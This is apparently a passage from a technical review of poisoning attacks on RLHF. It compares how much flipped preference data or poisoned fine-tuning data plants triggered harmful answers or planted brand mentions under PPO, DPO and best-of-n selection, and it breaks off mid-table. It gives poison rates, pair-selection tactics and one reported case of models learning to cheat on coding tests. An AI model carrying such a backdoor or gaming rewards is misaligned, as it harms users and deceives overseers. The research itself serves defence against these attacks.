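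An error in the reward model can also do harm without giving a bad response the top score. If the policy initially produces the bad response more often than the best one, a middling score may be enough to keep it producing the bad response for a long time. For the same reason, an error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise have kept producing.

Their main theorem shows that such a trap can stop training from favouring the highest-scoring response for as long as you like, if that response is rare enough and shares no features with the others. The same is true if the highest-scoring response is the attacker's. If harmful answers score 1, their advantage in the example is about 0.38, roughly twice that of refusals. But refusals are 900 times as common, so their logit grows more than 400 times as fast, and the harmful answers at first become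 rarer despite having the highest score. A model that already refuses reliably therefore has some protection against learning the harmful behaviour.

Attacks that flip labels weaken this protection because they both raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of refusals. If refusals in the example also scored −1, harmful answers would become more likely from the start, although slowly. The similarity between responses also matters. Shang and colleagues prove that if the features of the best and the mediocre response point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best one. If the two are very similar, rewarding the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best.

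They found some support for the trap in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts that each contained two formatting instructions. When the model initially satisfied one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could work better. They note that initial frequency was not the only factor, since in some cases the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit.

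Their evidence on rare errors is weaker. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and asked which measure of reward-model accuracy best predicted the improvement in the policy. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable responses didn't consistently improve the prediction. But this was a mild test, because they adjusted the probabilities for length. The adjustment shrinks a millionfold difference in probability between two 100-token responses to a 13% difference. The test also didn't involve a large planted bonus on one rare behaviour.

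### Poisoning the scores and the starting model separately

Sanderson and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they poisoned the reward model and the starting model separately as well as together. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. To poison 2% of these refusals, they replaced 90 of them with harmful answers to prompts that carried a trigger. They then ran PPO for one pass over the prompts from the preference data, with β = 0.3.

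| Fine-tuning data | Preference data | Harmful answers to triggered prompts after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% of pairs flipped | Near zero |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | Clean | Near zero, down from over 90% |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | 5% of pairs flipped | Frequent in larger models, near zero in the 1.7B model |

The first row may reflect how rarely the model produced harmful answers. It had learned from thousands of refusals and no harmful answers, so PPO probably had very few harmful answers to reward. On Llama, poisoning only 0.5% of the refusals used for fine-tuning, or about 22 examples, led to clearly more harmful answers when the trigger was present, as measured by a clean reward model. Across the grid of poison rates tested on Llama, that difference appeared only when both stages were poisoned. The paper's figure of success rates for the same grid is labelled as the 1.7B model,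 but the paper reports that this model resisted the attack, so the clean reward model's scores for Llama are safer evidence.

When each stage used a different trigger, with 1% of the refusals and 3% of the preference pairs poisoned, both triggers had a negligible effect at most on Llama after PPO. A model that gives harmful answers after one trigger doesn't necessarily give them after another, so Llama's rate of harmful answers after the second trigger may still have been close to zero before PPO. But 3% is also less than the 5% used in the main experiment, which could also explain the result.

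The KL penalty could instead explain why poisoning only the reward model failed. At β = 0.3, even with perfect optimization, harmful answers would need a reward bonus of about 2.1 points to become the majority if their base rate were one in a thousand, and about 4.1 points if it were one in a million. If the bonus was smaller than that, harmful answers would have stayed in the minority however long PPO ran. Poisoned fine-tuning removes both the sampling problem and the KL obstacle, because it makes the model produce harmful answers during training and makes those answers common under the reference policy.

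The second row of the table is harder to explain by sampling. In these experiments, only the flipped pairs carry the trigger, so a run with no flipped pairs would have had no triggered prompts. PPO would then have suppressed the harmful answers without ever sampling one after the trigger. The change must have spread from ordinary prompts. Sanderson and colleagues describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than removed.

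An extra round of clean DPO before PPO also suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. Cleaning the starting model can therefore block an attack that depends on a backdoor there, even if the reward model is still corrupt. However, a backdoor planted during the DPO round persisted into PPO.

The attack failed on the smallest model even with 10% of preference pairs flipped. Rarity doesn't explain this, because the model's poisoned fine-tuning should have given PPO plenty of harmful answers. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity for the combined attack to work. A small reward model might also have failed to learn the trigger, although Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, which used no trigger, succeeded with a reward model of only 770 million parameters.

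### The contrast with DPO

The same 1.7B model was easy to corrupt with DPO. After clean fine-tuning, Sanderson and colleagues got harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered prompts by flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs, and to all of them by flipping 2%. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, flipping 1% of the pairs was enough to get harmful answers to every triggered prompt. When they poisoned only the fine-tuning data, the effect did not survive clean DPO, even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

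DPO can train on a harmful answer that the policy rarely produces, because the dataset already contains it. Its gradient directly raises the log-probability of the preferred response. In a simple softmax policy, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the response's own logit is 1−π(y), which is close to 1 for a rare response. The corresponding factor in policy-gradient training is π(y). For a response with a probability of one in a thousand, the DPO factor is about a thousand times larger. DPO can still leave the response rare, as in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, because it rewards only a relative preference.

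Sanderson and colleagues did not strictly control their comparison between PPO and DPO. For DPO, they used β = 0.1 and updated all the model's weights. For PPO, they used β = 0.3 and trained only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model.

Other results make DPO's advantage look smaller. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, poisoned DPO with triggered label flips on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. When they chose the pairs at random, they needed to poison about 4 to 5% of the data, similar to the rate Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. If PPO needed that much poison only because it had to search for rare answers, random poisoning should have worked in DPO at a much lower rate.

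Choosing influential pairs to poison made a large difference in DPO. After five passes over the data on Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 when the poisoned pairs were a carefully chosen 0.5% of the data, compared with 2.26 for a random 0.5% and 3.43 for a random 4%. Rando and Tramèr had tried choosing the most harmful conversations for PPO and gained little. That fits the difference between the methods, because poisoned pairs train the policy directly in DPO but train only the reward model in PPO.

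### A successful attack from a benign start

Rando and Tramèr present the most direct challenge to the idea that reward-model poisoning works only if an earlier training stage is also poisoned. Their PPO attack succeeded at a 5% poison rate, where that of Sanderson and colleagues failed without poisoned fine-tuning. In the reported runs, the starting model had also been trained on the poisoned data, which would be consistent with both stages needing to be poisoned. But Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote, without giving figures, that they did this only for simplicity and that the attack also works with benign fine-tuning data.

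They also evaluated models that had gone through only the poisoned fine-tuning. At 5% and 10% poison, the trigger did not make these models' answers to unseen prompts more harmful, so PPO did more than preserve a backdoor that was already visible. The fine-tuned models could still have had a backdoor that the evaluation didn't detect. They evaluated their PPO models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. If they evaluated the fine-tuned models this way too, they could have missed a harmful answer that had a 20% chance of appearing in PPO's samples.

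The starting models also differed. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on replies that annotators had picked as the less harmful of two, which need not be refusals. Sanderson and colleagues trained on thousands of explicit refusals. A model only weakly trained to refuse could give harmful answers several percent of the time without any poison, and PPO would then find those answers quickly. Neither paper reports how often PPO sampled harmful answers to triggered prompts early in training, so this explanation is a guess. The measures of success also differed. Rando and Tramèr used average harmlessness scores, which can fall when answers become somewhat worse without complying with the request.

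One of Rando and Tramèr's findings suggests that training time limited their attack. At a 3% poison rate, it failed after one pass of PPO and succeeded after two. With a fixed β, the exact optimum would be the same in both cases, so the KL penalty alone cannot explain the difference. However, the attack was weaker after two passes at 3% than after one pass at 5%, even though the two passes used more triggered prompts. They conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy sees. A higher rate also makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, which increases the advantage each time the policy samples that answer.

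These results show that nobody has to plant the behaviour in the starting model first. The starting model may still need to produce it often enough for the amount of training. A cleaner test would vary only how often the starting model produces the behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this for ordinary reinforcement learning. Before identical training runs, the experimenters tune one copy of the model towards a target output and another away from it, until the second copy has almost no chance of producing it. Repeating this with a poisoned reward model could separate the effect of the behaviour's rarity from the effect of the bonus.

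### What brings a rare behaviour within reach

Training can still find a behaviour that the model rarely produces if it draws enough samples. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models seldom cheated on coding tasks before reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. Afterwards, one model cheated on 52% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with 0.5% after ordinary coding training. Another cheated on 13%, compared with 6.4%. The rewards came from deliberately hackable tasks instead of a poisoned reward model, but the search problem is the same. At a base rate of 0.5%, 2,000 samples contain about 10 examples of the behaviour. Wu and colleagues reached even higher rates after RLHF with a target behaviour that also started below 1%.

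Reusing the poisoned prompts in PPO gives the policy more chances to find the behaviour. Rando and Tramèr point out that a higher poison rate puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which helps exploration. An attack without a trigger doesn't depend on this reuse, because every sample is a chance to find the behaviour.

An attacker without access to the fine-tuning data can choose a behaviour that the model already shows. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only for things, such as very common names, that the clean model mentions in more than about 5.3% of its samples. The figure comes from their best-of-n experiments, so it is not a general threshold for PPO.

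The base rate also depends on the sampling temperature τ, which divides every logit before the softmax. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the one that starts the target behaviour has a probability of 0.1% at τ = 1. Its probability rises to about 1% at τ = 1.5 and 3% at τ = 2, and falls to about 0.005% at τ = 0.7. Developers raise the temperature so that the policy will try unusual answers, some of which are better, but this also makes it produce poisoned answers more often. Other unlikely tokens become more common too, so long answers soon lose quality.

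Restricting the choice of tokens makes the poisoned behaviour harder to find. Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If a name or phrase needs a token outside that list, the model has zero probability of producing it, and a reward bonus can't reinforce it until training on other responses has moved the token into the top 40.

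Indirect help from similar responses may matter most in practice, because a behaviour usually consists of many different responses. Suppose 1,000 equally likely phrasings of the same praise have a combined base rate of 0.1%. If the policy treated them as unrelated, each phrasing's logit would grow a thousand times more slowly than that of a single response with a 0.1% base rate, and the wait would rise from about 1,000 units of training time to about a million. If all the phrasings share one feature, rewarding any of them raises the logits of the rest, and the wait returns to about 1,000. A learned reward model may also give part of the bonus to milder versions of the target behaviour. If those versions are more common and have similar features, they can lead the policy towards the full behaviour before the policy has ever sampled it.

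Experiments confirm that rewarded behaviour spreads beyond the cases in training. In Rando and Tramèr's successful attacks, the trigger also worked on prompts and topics that the policy had not seen. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* learned to cheat in tasks that gave them tools, then also cheated in tasks without tools. The spread can be limited when new cases differ from those in training. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about one harmful topic, the attack succeeded at a 3% poison rate but carried over only weakly to other topics.

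## How much poisoned preference data does it take to change a PPO-trained model?

The best-known estimate is 5% of the preference pairs, from Rando and Tramèr's trigger attack. Wu and colleagues changed a policy by flipping only 1% of the labels, while Sanderson and colleagues failed with 5% unless they also poisoned the fine-tuning data. The amount needed depends on the target behaviour, the size of the reward bonus that the poisoned pairs produce, and the parts of PPO that delay or limit the bonus's effect.

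### Delays and limits in PPO

Clipping only delays the effect, because each update starts from the probability that the last one reached. It also removes some of the advantage of a large bonus, because tokens with advantages of 3 and 30 stop gaining at the same probability ratio. The earlier estimate of 34 increases to bring a behaviour from 0.1% to about 50% applies when the behaviour depends on a single token. If it depends on three tokens in a row, each with a probability of 10%, the base rate is still 0.1%, but about 12 updates are enough, because PPO clips each token separately and the three increases multiply.

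The learned baseline does not cancel the bonus either. Suppose responses to triggered prompts score Δ if they show the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. If a share q of them show it, the trained critic predicts a baseline score of qΔ. A response that shows the behaviour then has an advantage of (1−q)Δ, which shrinks as the behaviour spreads but stays positive until every response shows it. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far reduces noise in the gradient estimates without changing their average.

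An undertrained critic can delay the effect of poisoned preference data on the model. Many PPO implementations calculate advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which gives a token less credit for the final score the further it is from the end of the response. A common setting multiplies the credit by 0.95 for each token in between. If the critic does not yet predict a higher score when the poisoned text begins, a token 50 places before the end receives only about 8% of the credit for the bonus. This share grows as the critic learns which openings lead to high scores.

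The KL penalty limits how far the behaviour can spread. PPO usually deducts β log(π/π_ref) at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end. At the start of training the policy and the reference agree, so the deduction is zero and is not why a rare behaviour is slow to start. Once the behaviour has risen from 0.1% to 10% of responses, the penalty lowers the reward of each response that shows it by about 4.6β. With a bonus of 1 and β = 0.3, the behaviour stops spreading at about 2.7% of responses, however long training lasts.

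Each extra pass over the prompts gives the policy new samples to learn from. This brings the policy closer to the optimum under the KL penalty, but it does not change the optimum.

### Rando and Tramèr's dose experiment

Rando and Tramèr used the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, about 42,500 comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two replies. They poisoned the data at rates from 0.5% (212 pairs) to 10% (4,253 pairs) by adding a trigger to the prompts and swapping the labels. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested each on about 2,200 pairs with the trigger added. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer reply higher.

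| Poison rate | 7B, random pairs | 7B, most harmful pairs | 7B, one topic | 13B, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at 73–75% for the 7B models and 75–77% for the 13B models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack. With random selection, the first 0.5% of poison caused two thirds of the total fall in the 7B model's triggered accuracy. The curve then flattens because little is left to corrupt: a reward model that is right 74% of the time would score 26% if it reversed every judgement.

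Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO for one pass, always using a 7B reward model, and had each policy answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. They removed the trigger before a clean reward model scored the answers, so that only the answers could affect the result. The trigger made answers clearly more harmful at a 5% poison rate, and more so at 10%. Below 5% the attack failed. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

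Average scores on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same at every poison rate. But in the published samples at the 10% rate, both policies gave only an ellipsis in response to several dangerous questions that didn't contain the trigger. These responses would not necessarily lower a harmlessness score, because an ellipsis contains nothing harmful.

### Why ranking accuracy does not predict the threshold

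When the share of poisoned data rose from 4% to 5%, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell by only two points, but the attack on the policy went from failing to succeeding. Poisoning the most harmful pairs at 3% corrupted the reward model's rankings about as thoroughly as poisoning random pairs at 5%. However, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, published version) reports that selecting the most harmful pairs did not make the attack on PPO more efficient.

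Accuracy measures only which reply scores higher, not the size of the gap. The gap matters in PPO because a larger bonus makes the behaviour spread faster, and further against the KL penalty. Rando and Tramèr found that the reversal became more consistent at higher poison rates, especially on pairs where the reward model had been most confident without the trigger. They normalized the gaps before plotting them, so their figure does not show the bonus in reward points.

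A higher poison rate also puts more triggered prompts into PPO. With the simple policy from the previous section, a modest increase in training can produce a sudden change. Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the bonus is the same at every poison rate, there is no KL penalty, and the amount of training on triggered prompts is proportional to the poison rate. If a 5% poison rate is just enough to produce the behaviour in 50% of responses, then a 4% rate produces it in only 0.5%, and a 3% rate in 0.25%.

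In this model, a second pass at 3% would bring the behaviour above 99%, but the real attack was weaker after two passes at 3% than after one at 5%. The model reproduces that order only if the bonus at 3% is less than five sixths of the bonus at 5%. The extra triggered prompts alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the extra poisoned pairs probably also increased the bonus.

With 3% of the preference data poisoned, Rando and Tramèr tried training the policy for both helpfulness and harmlessness, because they suspected that harmlessness training alone might teach it to refuse everything. This did not help the backdoor generalize. Their single-topic attack succeeded at this rate, perhaps because about 1,300 triggered prompts on similar subjects can reinforce one another more than the same number spread across every kind of harmful request.

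Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't choose what the policy writes during PPO or label those answers directly. This explanation for RLHF's resistance to poison fits their results better than their other suggestion, that RLHF tolerates disagreement between annotators, because half a percent of poison was enough to mislead their reward models. The exact threshold depends on their set-up. They tuned the KL weight and the length of training to avoid garbled text, and they used conversations that other models had written. They think the attack might behave differently if developers collected preferences on the policy's own answers during training.

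### Length and punctuation

Some behaviours, such as writing longer answers, require much less searching. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs for users who pay by the token. They trained LLaMA 7B with one pass of PPO, using a reward model trained on harmlessness labels from a dataset of 330,000 comparisons. The attacker flipped 5% of the labels so that longer replies won. In one version the attacker picked pairs at random from those where the shorter reply had won, and in the other the attacker picked pairs for a large effect on length and a small effect on safety.

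| | Clean labels | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the reward model prefers the longer reply | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Answers that a moderation model marked as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

The selected flips changed the reward model's choice in a net total of fewer than 9% of test pairs, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment with 4% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy fell by 43 points, but the policy barely changed. The most likely reason for the difference is that every policy's answers already vary in length, so PPO can reward the longer ones from the first batch.

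Making answers longer also adds little to the KL penalty. As a rough model, suppose the policy stops after each token with a fixed probability. Increasing the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens then produces a KL divergence of about 0.05 per answer, whereas raising a behaviour from 1% to 50% of answers produces about 1.6.

Even when the target was length, 1% poison was too little for either kind of flip to make answers longer than the clean policy's on most prompts. The selected flips needed at least 3%, and their effect declined again above 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to their limit on damage to safety, which left the attacker fewer pairs with large differences in length. A poison rate is therefore of little use for judging an attack without a description of which pairs the attacker altered.

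They also varied the number of training passes. The reward model trained for one pass preferred long replies more strongly than those trained for two or three, but the policy trained on it wrote the shortest answers of the three. This is more evidence against judging an attack by the reward model's rankings. Extra passes of PPO made the answers longer and less harmful, so the attack became stronger and harder to notice.

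Their most dramatic result came from a different target, exclamation marks. After they flipped 5% of the labels to favour replies with more of them, exclamation marks appeared in 76% of the policy's answers, compared with 1.7% for a policy trained on clean labels. The attack strongly amplified an uncommon behaviour without a trigger or poisoned fine-tuning data. An exclamation mark is a single token that fits almost anywhere in an answer, so PPO has many chances to sample it. Few annotators would have chosen a reply for its punctuation, so the clean pairs probably did little to oppose the attack.

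Clean pairs offer far more resistance when the target behaviour is what they were collected to prevent. If every clean pair prefers the safer reply and an attacker flips a random share s of them, the Bradley-Terry model still gives the safer reply an advantage of

$$\ln\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

That is 2.9 points at 5%, 1.1 points at 25%, and zero at 50%. A trigger avoids this opposition because no clean pairs contain it. Pathmanathan and colleagues saw this difference in DPO. Without a trigger, they had to poison 25% of the data to make models harmful, even when they selected the pairs carefully. That had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%.

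### Dose curves without a reward model

DPO does not have to search for rare answers, so one might expect even a small dose to have a visible effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same dataset as Rando and Tramèr, and their harmfulness ratings (out of 5) for Llama 2 7B after five passes show how the effect of triggered flips grew with the dose:

| Poison rate | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
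|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs are chosen at random, the ratings stay flat up to 1% and are clearly higher at 4%, which looks like a threshold too. The often-quoted figure of 0.5% for DPO applies to selected pairs, and the attacker needs the full dataset and a copy of the model trained on clean data to make that selection. The best pairs also differ between models. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22%, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

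More training strengthened the attack here as well. With a selected 0.5% of pairs poisoned, the rating rose from 2.09 after two passes to 3.42 after five. Lowering β also strengthened the attack, because a lower β lets the DPO policy move further from the reference.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured a finer curve, also with DPO. They edited preferred replies to triggered prompts so that they mentioned a particular name, and then counted how often the trained model mentioned it when the trigger was present. They varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency f rose roughly in a straight line with the poison rate r. For Llama 3 8B and the name Tesla, the fitted line is

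$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41.$$

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, so 0.01% poison raises it from about 0.0605% to 0.0614%. The formula therefore does not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The large increases come at higher poison levels, where the same multiplier applies to a frequency that is no longer small.

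The straight line also fails once the name becomes common. For Llama 3 8B and the name Trump, the formula gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a 3% poison rate. In the main experiment at that rate, the attack raised the frequency by 86 percentage points. The fit for this name was the worst of the six, with an R² of 0.71.

A log-linear curve can look like a threshold when plotted on an ordinary scale. The next table compares the fitted DPO curve for Tesla with two calculations for a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%. The first calculation gives the optimum under a KL penalty if the bonus is proportional to the poison rate. The second is the earlier model of slow on-policy training, with a constant bonus and no KL penalty. Both calculations are set so that the behaviour's rate reaches 50% at a poison rate of 5%.

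| Poison rate | Fitted DPO curve | KL optimum | Slow on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 3% | 4.5% | 6% | 0.25% |
| 4% | 19% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 79% | 50% | 50% |

The KL optimum is close to the DPO curve because exponential tilting multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(Δ/β). If Δ grows in proportion to the poison rate, the behaviour's log frequency rises linearly with the poison rate until the behaviour is common. On-policy training can make the change much more abrupt, since the policy rarely samples the behaviour at first. The experiments do not measure how Δ depends on the poison rate, so the close match is at most suggestive.

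Poison rate alone cannot distinguish the last two columns in Rando and Tramèr's data. Greedy decoding can hide harmful answers until they become the most likely ones, so their results could show a sudden jump even if the probability rose smoothly. Their success with a second pass at 3% is better evidence that slow training contributed to the threshold. A useful follow-up would sample many answers to each triggered prompt at several poison rates and points during PPO.

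Differences between models can matter more than the choice of training method. Fu and colleagues attacked 21 models with DPO at a poison rate of 3%, a rate taken from Baumgärtner and colleagues' work on best-of-n. On average across four planted names, the attack raised a name's frequency by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5 14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Vulnerability also depended on the name, and Llama 3 8B was far easier to poison with Trump than with Tesla.

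Another experiment compared DPO with four related methods, using an attack meant to make answers less helpful or more harmful. IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, was the most resistant, but the attack had about three quarters as much effect on it as on DPO. None of the five methods uses a separate reward model, so the comparison provides no evidence about PPO.

### How many poisoned pairs theory requires

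Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to make the learner adopt a chosen policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that the attacker knows everything about the learner, and that the attacker can construct a pair with any desired difference in features. For a task with one response per prompt, the number n of poisoned pairs needed for RLHF with a KL penalty is at most

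$$\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega\|^2+2\|\omega\|\,m}{0.278}\right\rceil,$$

where m is the number of clean pairs, ω is the list of reward weights that would make the attacker's policy optimal, and λ is the strength of a term that keeps the weights small. The second part grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, because every clean pair may pull the reward away from the attacker's choice. This supports thinking in terms of a poison rate instead of a fixed number of pairs.

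The KL penalty coefficient β affects ω, the reward weights that the attacker has to produce. If the reward and the policy use the same features, ω is β times the difference between the parameters of the attacker's policy and those of the reference policy, so doubling β doubles ω.

The bound is far too loose to predict the experiments. With 40,000 clean pairs, weights of length 1 and a negligible λ, it gives about 287,000 poisoned pairs, seven times the number of clean ones. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison only about one pair in twenty. The bound covers the worst case, in which the clean pairs strongly oppose the target, but clean pairs without a trigger hardly oppose a trigger attack. Because the formula is an upper limit, it gives a number of poisoned pairs that is always enough, though far fewer might do. It therefore does not establish Yang and colleagues' claim that the attacker needs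 a number of pairs proportional to the dataset.

Nika and colleagues also compare the two training methods, and their conclusion seems to contradict the experiments. In their analysis, DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the attacker's policy gets further from the reference. The apparent contradiction arises partly because their RLHF learner always finds the exact optimum for the learned reward. It never has to sample a rare answer, so the analysis leaves out the main obstacle to attacking PPO.

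The comparison also doesn't cover many realistic cases. With λ = 1 and 40,000 clean pairs, it applies only if the parameters of the two policies are more than about 106 apart. Since the features have length at most 1, a difference that large could change the log-odds between two responses by more than 200, which is much more than most attacks would need.

Yang and colleagues show that an attacker who corrupts DPO by flipping existing labels must flip at least ‖g‖/(2β) of them, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy. For a fixed g, a smaller β weakens each flip and so raises this minimum. This does not necessarily contradict Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that a smaller β made their attack stronger, because g also changes with β. The minimum also applies to reaching one exact policy, while the experiment measured only how harmful the answers became.

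Yang and colleagues' guarantees do not extend to a policy trained on a poisoned reward model, so a limit on the number of flips needed to corrupt the reward does not limit the number needed to corrupt behaviour. Neither analysis can explain why poisoning 5% of the preference data was enough in Rando and Tramèr's experiment but not in Sanderson and colleagues' work.

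## Does picking the best of n samples pass the poison straight to the output?

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, without the gradient, critic or clipping that delay or limit the poison in PPO. If the reward model always scores the target behaviour highest, a single sample showing the behaviour is enough for it to reach the output, unlike in PPO. With a base rate of p, the chance that at least one of n samples shows it is 1−(1−p)^n, as in the earlier sampling table. For n = 32, this is 3.2% at a base rate of 0.1%, 27.5% at 1%, and 82% at 5.3%.

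### The limit set by n

Picking the best of n can only choose a response that the model samples, and the chance of sampling it at least once in n tries is at most n times its probability. Selection can therefore multiply the frequency of a behaviour by at most n, however high its score. Once the bonus lifts a response above the other n−1 samples, extra points have no effect. Exponential tilting has no such limit. In the running example with β = 0.1, it raised the behaviour from 0.1% of outputs to 96%, while picking the best of 32 can raise it to at most 3.2%.

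A small bonus multiplies the target behaviour's frequency by less than the limit of n, because a good ordinary response can still outscore a response that receives the bonus. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution and the behaviour is rare, a bonus of one standard deviation at n = 32 multiplies its frequency by about 5.5. Two standard deviations multiply it by 15, three by 26, and five by almost 32. With a bonus of one standard deviation and a base rate of one in a thousand, the behaviour would be selected most of the time only if the model drew several trillion samples per prompt.

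The KL divergence of the best-of-n output distribution from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 2.5 for n = 32. Many papers give this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so at n = 32 the error stays below 0.01 if no response is likelier than about one in 200,000.

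Long answers usually meet that condition. The KL divergence then depends only on n, so it is practically the same whether the reward model ranks excellent or poisoned answers highest. A developer who monitors the divergence would see no difference after an attack.

### Training on the winners

The limit is much weaker when the developer fine-tunes the model on the winning responses and then repeats the selection. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, k rounds have the same effect as picking the best of n^k samples from the original model:

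$$1-(1-p)^{n^k}.$$

Three rounds at n = 32 take 96 samples per prompt but are equivalent to one selection from 32,768. The table assumes the target behaviour always wins.

| Base rate | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27.5% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 10% | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 0.1% | 3% |

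The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. A behaviour a thousand times rarer takes two extra rounds, whereas in the simple model of policy-gradient training it takes a thousand times longer. Repetition also makes small bonuses dangerous. With a bonus of one standard deviation, a single selection would need trillions of samples, but repeated selection needs only about nine rounds.

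In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a gentler version of this loop, in which the best response is the most likely to be picked but is not certain to be. Each round still multiplies the probability of any output by at most the number of candidates. They prove that the model converges to the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. With very many candidates, t rounds give the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round, as it does when the reference policy is reset.

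Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing some of the original data into each round keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the reference, but this may not stop the poison. Suppose half of each training set comes from the reference policy and half from the winners, with n = 32, and the reference policy produces the target behaviour in one sample in a thousand. The behaviour then reaches 1.6% after one round, 20% after two and 50% after three, where it stays. While the behaviour is rare, it spreads whenever the winners make up more than 1/n of the training data.

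The reward model greatly helps the attacker in this loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a loop without a poisoned reward model, in which users, some of them malicious, pick the winners. Suppose 5% of users always pick the target behaviour if they see it, the others are indifferent to it, and each user chooses among 32 candidates. From a base rate of one in a thousand, the behaviour reaches only 1.5% after three rounds. If the same 5% poisoned the data for a reward model, and few clean pairs contradicted them, the reward model could favour the behaviour in every selection, and the behaviour would reach nearly 100% after three rounds.

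Wei and Zhang also prove that the loop still improves what ordinary users get if the malicious users' preferences are positively correlated with theirs. This guarantee does not hold if the correlation is negative, even when real data is added.

### The 24 attacks in *Best-of-Venom*

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of this loop with 32 samples per prompt. They wanted an 11-billion-parameter language model to mention a chosen company, organisation or group in a positive or negative light. They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They poisoned 1% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (about 349,000 comparisons of Reddit answers) and 4.6% of the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset (about 44,000 comparisons). They also planted replies in the fine-tuning data, making up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples respectively, so the model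 had already learned some of the behaviour before the first selection.

An attack counted as successful if the behaviour became more common over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 with a positive sentiment and 7 of the 12 with a negative one. The table shows eight of the attacks. The second column shows how often the reward model scored planted replies above the original preferred ones, and the others show the share of replies that mentioned the target name with the target sentiment.

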